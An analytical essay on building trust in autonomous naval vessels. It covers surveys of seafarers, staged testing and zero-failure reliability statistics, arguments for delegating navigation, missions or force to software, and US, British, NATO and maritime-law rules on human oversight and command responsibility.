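In the largest study of sailors' views on autonomous ships, Asbjørn Lein Aalberg of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology surveyed 2,016 bridge officers on Norwegian ships. He asked about trust but did not measure reliance. Of these officers, 1,009 captains and mates also wrote about safety in their own words. Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik sorted these answers into 12 topics with a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share.

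The officers wanted reliable equipment, backup systems and people who could take control, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026). Several asked for something close to the staging proposal. "These ships must be piloted over a long period with personnel on board," one wrote. Another wanted competent outsiders to judge the companies' safety proposals. Aalberg was surprised that many officers worried most that their own skills would fade if they sat watching a screen.

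Aalberg's team also spent nine days aboard highly automated ferries and interviewed 31 seafarers, according to SINTEF's *increased autonomy of maritime transport*. In his 2026 doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology*, he concluded that officers generally trust the automation they already have. They come to trust it when it handles the ship as a good sailor would. Officers strongly committed to their profession were especially likely to mistrust future autonomous ships.

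These results can't show whether the officers trust autonomous ships too little, because nobody has a reliability figure to compare their opinions with. The officers who wrote comments may also have had stronger views than those who didn't. All of them worked on merchant ships and ferries, so they had no reason to consider an enemy. Their reason for trusting existing automation should still concern navies, because sailors can see at once whether a ship steers well, but good steering doesn't show that the ship can tell a submarine from a whale.

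### From simulation to less supervision

In *How Autonomy Can Transform Naval Operations* (2012), a Naval Research Advisory Committee panel proposed that the US Navy build trust in autonomous systems by testing them much as it tests people, checking whether they can complete a task in varying conditions. Operators and machines would work together in repeated trials, both in simulation and at sea. The system would begin under full human control, and people would reduce their control as it proved capable. The panel also wanted sailors involved from the design stage, not just in the final trials.

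The panel did not say how many successful trials should come before each reduction in control. A navy could turn the panel's approach into a procedure with five stages.

| Stage | What the navy measures | Who decides to advance | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Rule violations, missed targets and false reports, including against hostile opponents | Independent testers | An unexplained failure, or sea data that contradict the simulator |
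| Supervised trials | How often people intervene, and what would have happened otherwise | Independent testers, after hearing from the supervisors | An intervention that prevented a collision or the loss of the ship |
| Narrow missions | Success at one job, checked against what really happened | Fleet commander, on the testers' advice | A false report of completion, or more failures than the stage allows |
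| Wider missions | Success in each new condition, and whether the ship asks for help when it should | Fleet commander, on the testers' advice | A failure in conditions that the ship had already mastered |
| Less supervision | Errors that people discover only afterwards | Senior commanders, within legal limits | A major software change or a new enemy tactic |

For the submarine patrol, simulation would include thousands of searches against programs that try to evade the ship. In supervised trials, the ship would search a training area while people watched from aboard or from another vessel. Gallup and Trask (2019), in *Analysis of a Lightly Manned Autonomous Combat Capability (LMAAC) Concept*, proposed a similar "bridge" between manned and unmanned fleets, a warship with a crew of 15. They expected trust to come from using the systems in realistic situations.

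A narrow mission might be to listen along one line for ten days and report every contact. A friendly submarine would cross the line at unannounced times, and comparing the submarine's log with the ship's reports would show what the ship had missed. Ocean gliders, small underwater vehicles that collect measurements, had reached this stage by 2012. The panel found that they could cross an area and gather data without supervision, and that one person would soon be able to look after ten of them. But it also noted that commercial underwater vehicles did the job they were designed for and didn't adapt easily to others. Success at one narrow mission is therefore poor evidence that a system is ready for a wider one.

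The navy would then add one new condition to the mission at a time, such as shallow water, heavy traffic or a jammed radio, so that it could tell what had caused a failure. It would reduce supervision separately. Operators might check the ship every hour at first, then every six hours, then once a day. If the navy moved the ship to shallow water and stopped the hourly checks in the same month, it would have fewer chances to notice errors just when they were most likely.

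The company that built the ship shouldn't decide whether it moves to the next stage, because both the company and a fleet commander who needs the ship for next month's deployment have an interest in the ship passing. Independent testers should therefore set the pass mark before the trials start and publish their verdict within the navy, even if the commander then decides to accept the risk.

The rules for sending a system back to an earlier stage also need to allow for some failures. A ship that succeeds in 99% of missions has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100. If every failure sent it back to simulation, even a very good ship might never finish the procedure. Testers could decide in advance how many failures to allow, and count a missed submarine toward that limit. A false report of completion is more serious, because it casts doubt on every earlier success that the navy knows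 about only from the ship's own reports.

### What the US Navy has in place

The US Navy has a six-phase process for developing autonomous systems, but it serves a different purpose. Pete Small, then the programme manager for unmanned maritime systems, described it in Seapower's *Navy Implements New Process to Standardize Development of Autonomous Unmanned Systems*.

| Phase | What it provides |
|---|---|
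| Software factory | Rapid development, testing and certification of software |
| DevSecOps | Automated tools for building and installing software securely |
| Peer groups | Experts who identify gaps, requirements and measures of performance |
| Common Control | One way to plan missions and control different vehicles |
| Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture | Standard connections between pieces of autonomy software |
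| Data | Information for developing AI and autonomy |

These six phases are parts of a system for producing and sharing software, not steps that each give a vessel more authority. The staged procedure would still depend on them. The peer groups could choose what to measure at each stage, and automated tools could rerun old tests whenever a supplier changes the software. Standard connections would let the Navy replace one company's route planner without replacing the rest of the program, which would limit how much it had to retest.

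The 2026 trials of medium vessels had a pass mark. According to Military Times' *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* (2026), the Navy had asked for vessels that could operate by themselves day and night, survive sea state seven (waves of roughly 6 to 9 metres), keep working without sending radio signals, and monitor and report their own condition. Seven companies took vessels to sea. The Vanguard USA reported that six met the terms of their agreements and that the seventh, Birdon, did not.

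The Navy then bought ten vessels each from Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries and Saronic. It chose the companies for their combination of autonomy, performance, design, production schedule and cost, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Awards Contracts To Three MUSV Phase One Trials Winners*. The awards therefore don't show how well any winner did on autonomy alone. A company with slightly worse software could have won by offering a cheaper ship or an earlier delivery.

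The second phase of these trials gives companies another chance to enter, rather than setting a harder stage for the vessels that passed the first. Testing is due to start no earlier than 16 November, and proposals will be accepted over five years. Christopher Miller, who runs the programme, said he was relaxing some requirements to keep "a healthy competitive industrial base", Military Times reported. The harder stages will have to come after the vessels are delivered. The first are due by the end of September 2027, according to ExecutiveGov. It is reasonable for the Navy to buy the ships before learning how to use them if it supervises them closely in the meantime.

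The published accounts don't give the number of times each vessel made the 26-hour run. A single success would be very weak statistical evidence, because it would rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%.

### How many successes are enough

That 5% comes from the zero-failure test, a standard way to judge a system that has not yet failed. Suppose a ship succeeds in each mission with probability R, and the missions are independent. It then completes n missions in a row with probability Rⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true reliability is at least R, the navy needs a run of successes so long that a ship with reliability R would manage it no more than 5% of the time:

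Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R)

Demonstrating 90% reliability takes 29 missions, and demonstrating 99% takes 299. The table shows how long seven ships would need to complete these missions if each one lasted 30 days and every ship left again as soon as it returned. The last column shows why a navy might hesitate to use this test.

| Reliability to prove | Missions without a failure | Time with seven ships | Chance that a 99% reliable ship passes |
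|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 2 months | 87% |
| 90% | 29 | 5 months | 75% |
| 95% | 59 | 9 months | 55% |
| 99% | 299 | 3.5 years | 5% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 35 years | Almost none |

A ship that is exactly 99% reliable would nearly always fail the test for 99% reliability, and one that is 99.9% reliable would have a 74% chance of passing. The test protects the navy from accepting a bad ship but also rejects many good ones. The times in the table are the shortest possible. With 15 days in port between missions, the 299 missions would take more than five years.

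The navy can allow for one failure by planning a longer test, with 46 missions to support 90% reliability or 473 to support 99%. It must choose the longer test before it starts. If it instead plans 29 missions and extends the test to 46 when one fails, a ship that is only 90% reliable has about a 7% chance of passing, rather than 5%, because it gets a second attempt.

More ships would provide the evidence faster, as long as they run the same software. The 30 medium vessels on order could complete 299 missions in ten months. But Huntington Ingalls will use its own Odyssey software. If the other two builders also use their own, each builder's software will run on only ten vessels, and completing 299 missions with it would take two and a half years.

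The same arithmetic shows roughly how much evidence manufacturers' trials provide. Saronic's trial of eight Corsairs in January 2026 included more than 30 harbour transits, according to MarineLink's *Saronic Completes Multi-Day Corsair Deployment with 24/7 Operations* (2026). Thirty transits without a failure would support about 90% reliability at harbour transits, but Saronic did not publish a count of failures. It also wanted to push the boats beyond their limits and find things to improve, so a trial with no failures would have been too easy. Staff supervised from the shore and from support boats at sea.

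The maker of the T38 Devil Ray drew a stronger conclusion from the boat's eight-day trial off California. MarineLink's *MARTAC T38 USV Completes 8-Day Autonomous Mission Offshore* reports that the boat avoided several fixed and moving objects, which the company took as further proof that its software complies with the COLREGs. Even if the boat had met ten other vessels and handled every encounter correctly, that would support a compliance rate of only 74%.

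### Why 299 successes may prove less

Software changes too fast for a test that takes three and a half years. If the supplier releases a new version every three months, seven ships complete only 21 missions with each version. A perfect record over 21 missions supports 87% reliability. A navy could also count earlier missions if the update only changed the colour of a warning light, but not if it replaced the program that classifies sonar contacts. Most updates fall between these two, and even a small correction can have effects that its programmer didn't expect.

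If a navy froze the software instead, its ships would sail with faults the supplier had already fixed, and an enemy would have years to study the same version.

The test results also apply only to missions like those tested. Suppose a ship succeeds in 99% of peacetime missions but in only half of those where an enemy jams its radio and tries to deceive its sensors. If one wartime mission in ten involves such interference and the rest are like peacetime missions, the overall wartime success rate is 94%. It falls to about 75% if half the missions involve interference. The navy could not predict either rate from peacetime missions alone, even if all 299 succeeded.

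Opponents can also make an accurate result out of date by learning how the ship behaves. A submarine captain who learns that the ship always slows down to listen at dawn can cross the strait at noon. The simulated attackers in Sitorus and colleagues' work similarly adapted to a ship's new behaviour. The ship's earlier successes stay on its record, so the record will make the ship look better than it now is.

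Missions may also be less independent than the formula assumes. Seven ships searching the same strait in the same week share the weather, the traffic and the friendly submarine. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of missions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ships in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With seven ships and a correlation of 0.2, 299 missions provide about as much evidence as 136 independent ones. To get the evidence of 299 independent missions, the navy would need about 658 in total, which would take nearly eight years.

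Finally, the navy has to know whether each mission succeeded. If it discovers only half of all failures, because some submarines slip past without anyone finding out, 299 apparent successes support 98% reliability instead of 99%, which allows twice as many failures. On a real patrol, it could discover far fewer than half.

### Making each mission count for more

A navy can reduce the number of missions needed at sea by giving some credit for simulation. Suppose the testers decide that a good record in the simulator is worth 150 successful missions. That would leave 149 to complete at sea, which seven ships could do in under two years. The figure of 150 is a judgement, and the testers should have to defend it. The best evidence would be that the simulator had predicted the ship's failures at sea before they happened, because a simulator that predicts only successes may leave out the conditions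 that make missions at sea difficult.

To check this, the testers could repeat some sea missions in the simulator with the same weather, traffic and submarine track. If the ship detects the submarine at 6 miles in the simulator but only 3 miles at sea, the simulator's model of how sound travels is probably wrong, and the simulated searches are weak evidence until someone corrects the model.

Testing parts of the mission separately can save even more time. Suppose a mission depends on five parts: navigation, search, classification, decisions after losing contact, and the final report. If each is 99.8% reliable and they fail independently, the whole mission is 99% reliable. To be 95% confident about all five together, the navy can require 99% confidence in each, which takes 2,301 tests of each part without a failure. At an hour per test, that is about 11,500 hours, compared with 215,000 hours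 at sea for the 299 full missions.

Testing each part separately misses failures that occur when the parts interact. For example, the navigation software might turn the ship sharply to avoid a ferry and disrupt the sonar just as a submarine passed, even though each part worked correctly. The navy would still need to test some complete missions, chosen to force such conflicts.

The third remedy is to limit where and how the ship may operate. If it has proved reliable only in deep water and moderate seas, the navy can restrict it to those conditions and have it withdraw or call for help when they change. The MASS Code's operational envelope applies the same idea to merchant ships. Such limits make modest evidence useful, because the navy doesn't have to make claims about conditions it hasn't tested.

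However, widening the limits quickly increases the number of missions needed. Proving 90% reliability separately in deep and shallow water, and in calm and rough seas, takes four sets of 29 missions. Seven ships would need 17 months for these 116 missions. Testing each combination with and without jamming would take 232 missions and almost three years. The navy can save time by testing some combinations only in simulation, but these should be the ones it understands best, which are unlikely to include jamming in shallow water.

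An enemy can also push a ship outside its limits, for instance by jamming its radio. Limits are much less useful against conditions an opponent can create than against those nobody controls, such as depth and weather.

### What sailors learn by using the ships

Richards thinks navies put too much weight on whether a ship meets its requirements. He distinguishes evaluation, which tests whether a prototype meets a requirement, from experimentation, which examines whether the requirement should change. A ship could pass every test and still not be what the navy needs. Only sailors who use it with the fleet are likely to discover that its reports are in a form nobody can use, or that it is better at a job its designers never considered. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, described such discoveries in Replicator, an American programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems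 quickly.

His main historical example is the aircraft carrier. In the 1920s, naval officers didn't know whether carriers, seaplanes or airships would matter most. Captain Joseph Reeves used the experimental carrier Langley to try new ways of loading and launching aircraft, over the objections of pilots who thought them dangerous. In a 1929 exercise, he sent the carrier Saratoga ahead of the fleet with a single cruiser to launch a dawn attack on the Panama Canal. The attack showed what a carrier operating independently could do, which no engineering test of the Saratoga could have shown because the tactics were new.

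Richards mentions that the exercise also counted the Saratoga as sunk three times. This is a good reason to trust the lesson, because the carrier faced an opposing force and the Navy recorded its failures along with its success. If the Saratoga had only sailed with friendly ships and launched aircraft in good weather, sailors would have become just as familiar with it but learned much less about how easily an enemy could sink it.

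Modern deployments don't always produce such a record. On their five-month Pacific deployment in 2023, the four American prototypes travelled a combined 46,651 nautical miles, mostly under autonomous control. Richards values the deployment for what it taught about warfare. But he also cites the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It found in January 2026 that the fleet organisations that operate ships have an inconsistent role in planning tests. Sailors may therefore learn a great deal that never reaches the people who set requirements or write software.

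He doesn't address another danger, which is that people who work beside a ship for months without an accident will come to trust it, whether or not the statistics justify that trust. Officers on the Norwegian ferries trusted automation that behaved like a good sailor, and supervisors would probably come to trust an unmanned warship in the same way. If seven ships each completed three uneventful month-long patrols, the people watching would think them very dependable. That record would support a claim of 87% reliability, but only if someone had checked that no submarine got past.

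Richards is right that a navy can't learn from tests alone what to ask of these ships, so it should give them to sailors early, while the design is still inexpensive to change. But it shouldn't reduce supervision just because the sailors have got used to the ships. It should revise the tests based on experience at sea, then use the results to decide how much supervision the ships need.

The navy can use one voyage both to test a ship and to let sailors experiment with it, if it prepares in advance. Before Seahawk leaves with a carrier group, for example, testers could write down what it should detect, when it should signal for help and what would count as a failure. Sailors could still try out other uses during the voyage. If the ship never came near a submarine, they might learn a lot about refuelling, radio links and repairs, but the number of successful searches would not increase.

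## How militaries justify giving machines more authority by degrees

Trial results can show how reliably a ship does a job, but someone still has to decide whether it may do that job alone. A navy can give a ship's software three kinds of authority. Autonomous sailing needs only navigation autonomy, while delegated missions also need mission autonomy. With delegated force, the software selects a target and attacks it.

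Militaries generally promise to give machines more authority gradually, so that they can find mistakes while little is at stake. *Navy Presses Ahead With Unmanned Vessels* (Klare, 2021) describes how the US Navy offered Congress a step-by-step approach after lawmakers cut its budget for unmanned ships. Lawmakers had also barred the Navy from arming those ships until the defence secretary certified that the weapons would comply with the law of war.

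Going slowly is a method, though, and a navy still needs a reason to go at all. Officials and politicians give six.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Some jobs are likely to kill sailors. A ship with nobody aboard can do them. | Navies should use ships that need no crew. |
| Money | Budgets are limited. Unmanned ships are cheaper, and a larger fleet is harder to defeat. | Navies should buy many ships that need few people. |
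| Crews | A bigger fleet needs more sailors. Navies can't recruit enough. | Software should take over part of the crew's work. |
| Rivals | Rivals are giving machines more authority. A navy that doesn't will lose. | The navy should do the same. |
| Speed | Some attacks leave only seconds to respond. People need longer. | Software should make those decisions. |
| Lost contact | An enemy can cut the radio link. A ship that waits for orders is then useless. | The ship should be free to act alone. |

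### Danger, money and crews

Senator Rick Scott opened a hearing in April 2026 by saying that unmanned vessels reduce the risk to American sailors and Marines, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026). But a sailor who steers a boat by radio from 50 miles away is as safe as one who leaves it to its software. The argument therefore supports taking people off the ship, and letting the ship sail itself where the radio link might fail. It doesn't support letting the ship choose targets, because a sailor can approve a shot from a safe distance.

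The number of lives saved is also easy to overcount. Gassler and Trinque (2026), in *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, told senators that medium unmanned vessels could accept more risk than crewed ships. If the Navy sends these vessels on missions it would never have given a crewed ship, it gains new options but keeps no sailors out of danger, because none would have gone.

Jenkins said that there was "no scenario in which we will have unlimited resources", so the cost of each vessel had to come down. Scott cited the $3.6 billion that Congress has set aside for unmanned surface vessels. At the $40 million per vessel the Navy paid in September, that would buy 90 medium vessels, with nothing left for payloads.

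The saving is greatest when one person can supervise several ships, so this argument supports delegated missions as well as autonomous sailing. Delegating the approval of shots would save almost nothing, though, because approving one takes a person a few minutes and is rarely necessary.

A shortage of crews, if there is one, is another reason to give machines more authority. The US Navy missed its recruiting target by more than 7,000 sailors in 2023, then met its targets in the next two years. But unmanned ships also need skilled people. "There is no Navy without sailors, and that includes our USVs," Rear Admiral Derek Trinque told the hearing. An unmanned fleet needs fewer cooks and more technicians, so it would ease a shortage only if technicians are easier to find than cooks.

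### Rivals, speed and lost contact

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster. He wrote that competitors were already using it "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports similar reasoning in the US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April. According to the doctrine, the speed of war and rivals' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

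Gassler told senators that adversaries were investing in large numbers of cheap systems. That is a good reason to build cheap ships and defences against those systems, but it is a reason to copy a rival's rules on who may fire only if those rules give the rival an advantage.

Some rivals may already have delegated the decision to fire to machines. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. But the V2U is a small drone that flies short missions, so it offers little evidence of whether a ship would fight better if it chose its own targets for ten days.

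Whether a rival's behaviour justifies delegating firing decisions to machines depends on whether the software works. Suppose two navies each score 3 points if both keep people in charge of firing, and 2 if both delegate it. If only one delegates, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each navy then does better by delegating, whatever the other does, and both end up with 2 points instead of 3. These scores apply only if the software works. If its mistakes, such as sinking a neutral ship, lower a delegating navy's score by 2, then keeping people in charge is the better choice whatever the rival does. A navy therefore needs test evidence before it can cite a rival's behaviour as a reason to delegate. If the software does work, the same scores support a treaty, since both navies would gain from mutual restraint.

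Speed is the best argument for letting a machine decide to use force, in a narrow set of cases. Suppose an unmanned ship's radar is 10 metres above the water and a missile is approaching at a height of 5 metres. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 22 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, it arrives 74 seconds later. If the radar needs 10 seconds to confirm the track, and the ship has to launch a defensive missile at least 15 seconds before impact, a person has 49 seconds to decide. If the incoming missile is three times as fast, the person has no time to decide.

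A submarine hunt is slow enough for a person to approve an attack if the communications link works. Software can also speed up a decision without making it, by sorting sensor data and proposing options. The Pentagon described the AI tools it announced in June as a way to get information to commanders faster while people decided on targets.

Loss of contact is the strongest argument for delegating missions, because an enemy can defeat a ship that depends on its communications link by jamming that link. But a ship can act without attacking, by continuing to listen, tracking a vessel or going home, so this argument alone doesn't justify delegating the use of force.

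That step depends on how bad a mistake would be. Let B be the benefit of sinking an enemy ship, C the cost of sinking a neutral one by mistake, and p the probability that the target is an enemy. Firing has a positive expected value only if:

p > C / (B + C)

If the mistake is 20 times as bad as the success is good, p has to exceed 95%. If it is 100 times as bad, as it might be in a crisis short of war, p has to exceed 99%. A commander could set this threshold before the ship sails. But p comes from the ship's own classifier, which an enemy can try to fool, for example by making a merchant ship look like a warship.

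Software doesn't always have to choose the target when a drone loses its link to its operator. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the targets on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones could then adjust their flight even after losing the signal. An unmanned ship could similarly attack a harbour installation that a commander had chosen before the ship left. This works much less well against a submarine that still has to be found.

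| Argument | Autonomous sailing | Delegated missions | Delegated force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Yes, where a link might fail | Only where a link might fail | No |
| Money | Yes | Yes, if one person can supervise several ships | No |
| Crews | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Rivals | Only if it gives an advantage | Only if it gives an advantage | Only if it gives an advantage |
| Speed | Helps to avoid collisions | Rarely | Yes, against incoming missiles |
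| Lost contact | Yes | Yes | Weakly, except in defence |

Admiral Gary Roughead, who headed the US Navy from 2007 to 2011, takes nearly the same position. He believes people should decide whether to fire, except in immediate self-defence. A missile 20 seconds away clearly falls within the exception, and shooting it down kills nobody. A speedboat with five people in it is a harder case. The captain of a crewed ship may have to fire to save the crew, but an unmanned ship would be killing people to protect equipment worth about $40 million. Roughead's exception is therefore easier to justify for an unmanned ship if it covers missiles and drones but not boats with people aboard.

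### What the American directive permits

The main American limit is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. As far as is publicly known, the January 2023 text still applies.

The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once it is switched on. A semi-autonomous system attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

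Three senior officials have to approve a new autonomous weapon before it enters formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A similar group has to approve it again before it enters service. Among other things, they check that developers have planned or carried out tests against an enemy who adapts, and that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or ask an operator. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, which matters a great deal for ships.

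| Ship | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| Unarmed ship that hunts submarines by itself | No, the directive doesn't cover it |
| Armed ship that attacks only targets a person has selected | No |
| Ship that shoots at incoming missiles by itself while a person can stop it | No |
| The same ship, if it is meant to keep shooting after losing contact | Yes |
| Ship that finds and attacks submarines by itself | Yes |

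The exemption for defending unmanned vessels is wider than the one for defending crewed ships. Automatic defences on a crewed ship qualify only against attacks that are urgent or that come in overwhelming numbers. For an unmanned vessel, the directive requires only that an operator supervises the weapon and that the targets are "materiel", meaning equipment. Since a crewed speedboat is equipment with people in it, the exemption could cover firing on one, which is the hardest use to justify.

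Supervision is a more effective limit. An operator has to be able to intervene before the weapon does unacceptable damage, which is impossible without a communications link. A ship therefore loses the exemption when an enemy jams its radio, which is when it most needs to defend itself alone.

Excluding unarmed ships makes sense for a directive about weapons, but it leaves a gap in the review. Suppose an unarmed ship classifies a contact as a submarine and sends its position to a destroyer, which fires. A person approved the attack, but the decisive judgement may have come from software that never went through the review. Just Security raises the same concern about networks in which much of the autonomy lies outside the weapon.

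"Appropriate" human judgement has no agreed definition. The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the term was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgement depends on the situation. This flexibility is reasonable, since missile defence and submarine hunting call for different kinds of supervision, but it also makes a violation hard to prove.

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that Directive 3000.09 keeps a human operator "in the loop". But the think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the original directive neither required this nor banned autonomous weapons. The 2023 version does neither, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response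 to the ethical and legal risks.

A rule also needs people to apply it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its 10 posts by February. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles are guidance, separate from the directive. But the uncertainty about monitoring matters because the stages of authority depend on it.

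### British and NATO rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its rulebook, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, whether or not a weapon is involved, so it would apply to the sonar software on an unarmed Type 92. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer to answer for its use of AI. The rulebook puts into practice five principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the reduction of bias and harm.

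Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this by supervising the weapon as it operates or by setting its limits beforehand. The policy could therefore permit a ship to fire while out of contact if its commander had already set the area, time and type of target. Ministers have said they don't intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, but a weapon working within preset limits may not count as fully autonomous.

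NATO adopted six principles for using AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Governability is the hardest to meet for a ship on a long patrol, since people must be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. A fleet can't do that directly while the ship isn't communicating, so the ship would need automatic limits, such as weapons that lock after a set time. The principles set no threshold for compliance, and each member country applies them through its own rules.

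### Whether an unmanned ship is a warship

The law of the sea raises the question of whether an unmanned ship can be a warship, which doesn't arise for a drone on land. Under Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must belong to a country's armed forces, carry marks of its nationality, be commanded by a commissioned officer, and have a crew under armed forces discipline. An unmanned ship can meet the first two requirements. It can meet the other two only if the law allows its commander and crew to be somewhere other than on board.

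The American view is that unmanned vessels can meet the convention's requirement for a commander and crew. The convention doesn't state that the commander and crew must be aboard, although its drafters probably never imagined anything else. Trinque described an arrangement that fits this reading, in which squadrons of sailors operate the unmanned vessels under an ordinary chain of command.

In peacetime, other countries may not board or seize a warship. In war, the traditional view is that only warships may attack enemy ships or stop and search merchant ships. Government vessels on non-commercial service have the same immunity as warships, but this doesn't give them the right to fight. An unmanned survey boat can therefore manage without warship status, but an unmanned missile carrier probably can't.

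Two current plans could weaken the claim. The US Navy is considering contractor-operated vessels, according to Gassler and Trinque, and a company's employees aren't normally under military discipline. Delegation could also make it less clear that an officer is in command. An officer who steers a ship by radio plainly commands it, but that is harder to argue for one who sets limits and then hears nothing for ten days. When admirals commanded ships that were out of contact in the past, those ships had captains aboard.

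Britain is still working out how to regulate and classify uncrewed surface vessels. Defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that work on this was continuing with the Defence Maritime Regulator, Allison (2026) reported in September in *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress*. Existing defence maritime regulations apply in the meantime. Jenkins wants to "ruthlessly remove unnecessary regulations" so that new systems get to sea sooner. But a clear classification for these vessels would help him, because a captain who doesn't know whether his ship counts as a warship can't be sure what it may lawfully do.

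### Who answers for a delegated decision

A commander who delegates a task remains responsible for it. The law is fairly clear when the subordinates are human. Commanders are liable for crimes they ordered, and for crimes they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Software can't commit a crime, so a court would have to examine the commander's own choices.

Suppose testers have approved an unmanned ship only for deep water, and a commander sends it into shallow water, where it sinks a fishing boat. The commander ignored a known limit and is plainly at fault. If the ship instead sinks the boat in deep water, after passing every test, the commander may have acted reasonably. The country might still owe compensation, but perhaps no individual has committed a crime.

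Fault is harder to assign when the situation changes after a person has chosen the target. In Just Security's example, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, or whether the commander answers for the result. At sea, a group of missile boats that scatters at 30 knots could be anywhere within 10 nautical miles after 20 minutes, an area of about 314 square nautical miles that may also contain ferries and fishing boats. A commander's order should therefore state when it expires and what the ship must do if the group breaks up.

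### Objections to gradual transfer

Critics worry that each small step makes the next one seem minor. Suppose a navy lets an unmanned ship attack submarines within 50 nautical miles of a convoy, and extends that distance by 10% after every month without an accident. Each extension looks small, but after ten such months the limit is about 130 nautical miles and the area is nearly seven times as large.

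Sometimes the next step doesn't require new engineering. Just Security describes the Altius, an attack drone from Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although in practice an operator makes the final decision to attack. A change of policy would be enough to remove the operator from that decision.

The best way to judge a proposal to give a machine more authority is to compare it with the last version that went through a full review, not with last month's version. Directive 3000.09 does this in principle, by requiring a new review if a weapon's software, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from what officials approved. But a programme office that wants to avoid a review has a reason to decide that a change isn't substantial. Independent testers could make that decision instead.

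Another objection is that supervisors come to approve whatever the software recommends. Suppose software recommends 1,000 attacks in a series of exercises and is wrong about 20 of them. A careful supervisor who catches 80% of the errors lets four through, while one who approves out of habit and catches only 10% lets 18 through. In both cases, the records show that a person approved every attack that went ahead.

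A navy can measure how reliably supervisors catch a machine's errors by planting false recommendations in exercises, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test screeners. If a supervisor who normally catches 80% of errors is shown ten false recommendations, the chance of catching three or fewer is less than one in a thousand, so a result that low would be a clear warning.

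Human approval doesn't guarantee a good decision. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's own system correctly showed it climbing. The incident doesn't show that software would have made the right decision, because the system's height reading was only one of the facts the captain had to judge.

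Critics also argue that responsibility becomes harder to trace as more people share a decision. A wrongful sinking might involve a programmer, a tester, the official who approved the weapon, the commander who set its limits and the supervisor who was watching eight other ships. The official quoted by NOTUS said responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command. This keeps anyone from blaming the software, but it could put the blame on a supervisor who had no real chance to intervene.

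In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, agrees that people in the chain of command should answer for military AI. But he says this works only if those who enforce the rules respect outside checks, and he wants Congress to continue its oversight. A navy could also record which officer granted each increase in a ship's authority and on what evidence. That officer would then answer for the limits on the ship's authority, and the supervisor would answer only for what a person at that screen could have noticed.

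The hardest objection to answer is that authority is difficult to take back in war. Suppose a navy has 30 unmanned ships and starts with one supervisor for each, in three shifts, which takes 90 people. As trust grows, it lets each supervisor watch ten ships and needs only nine people. If the software then fails against a new enemy tactic, the navy has to find 81 more trained supervisors in the middle of a war to return to one per ship. An order to stop might not reach the ships if the enemy is jamming their communications.

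Political pressure would also favour giving machines more authority. Directive 3000.09 allows the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review for urgent military need, and it sets no end date for a waiver. Officials who granted one in a crisis would find it hard to withdraw while the weapon seemed to be helping.

A partial remedy is to make authority expire automatically. A ship's permission to fire could lapse after 48 hours unless a commander renewed it, so nobody would have to send a recall order through the jamming. An enemy could then disarm the ship by jamming it for two days, but for most missions that is better than having a ship nobody can stop. The navy would also have to keep enough supervisors in training to take back control, which would use up some of the money delegation was supposed to save.

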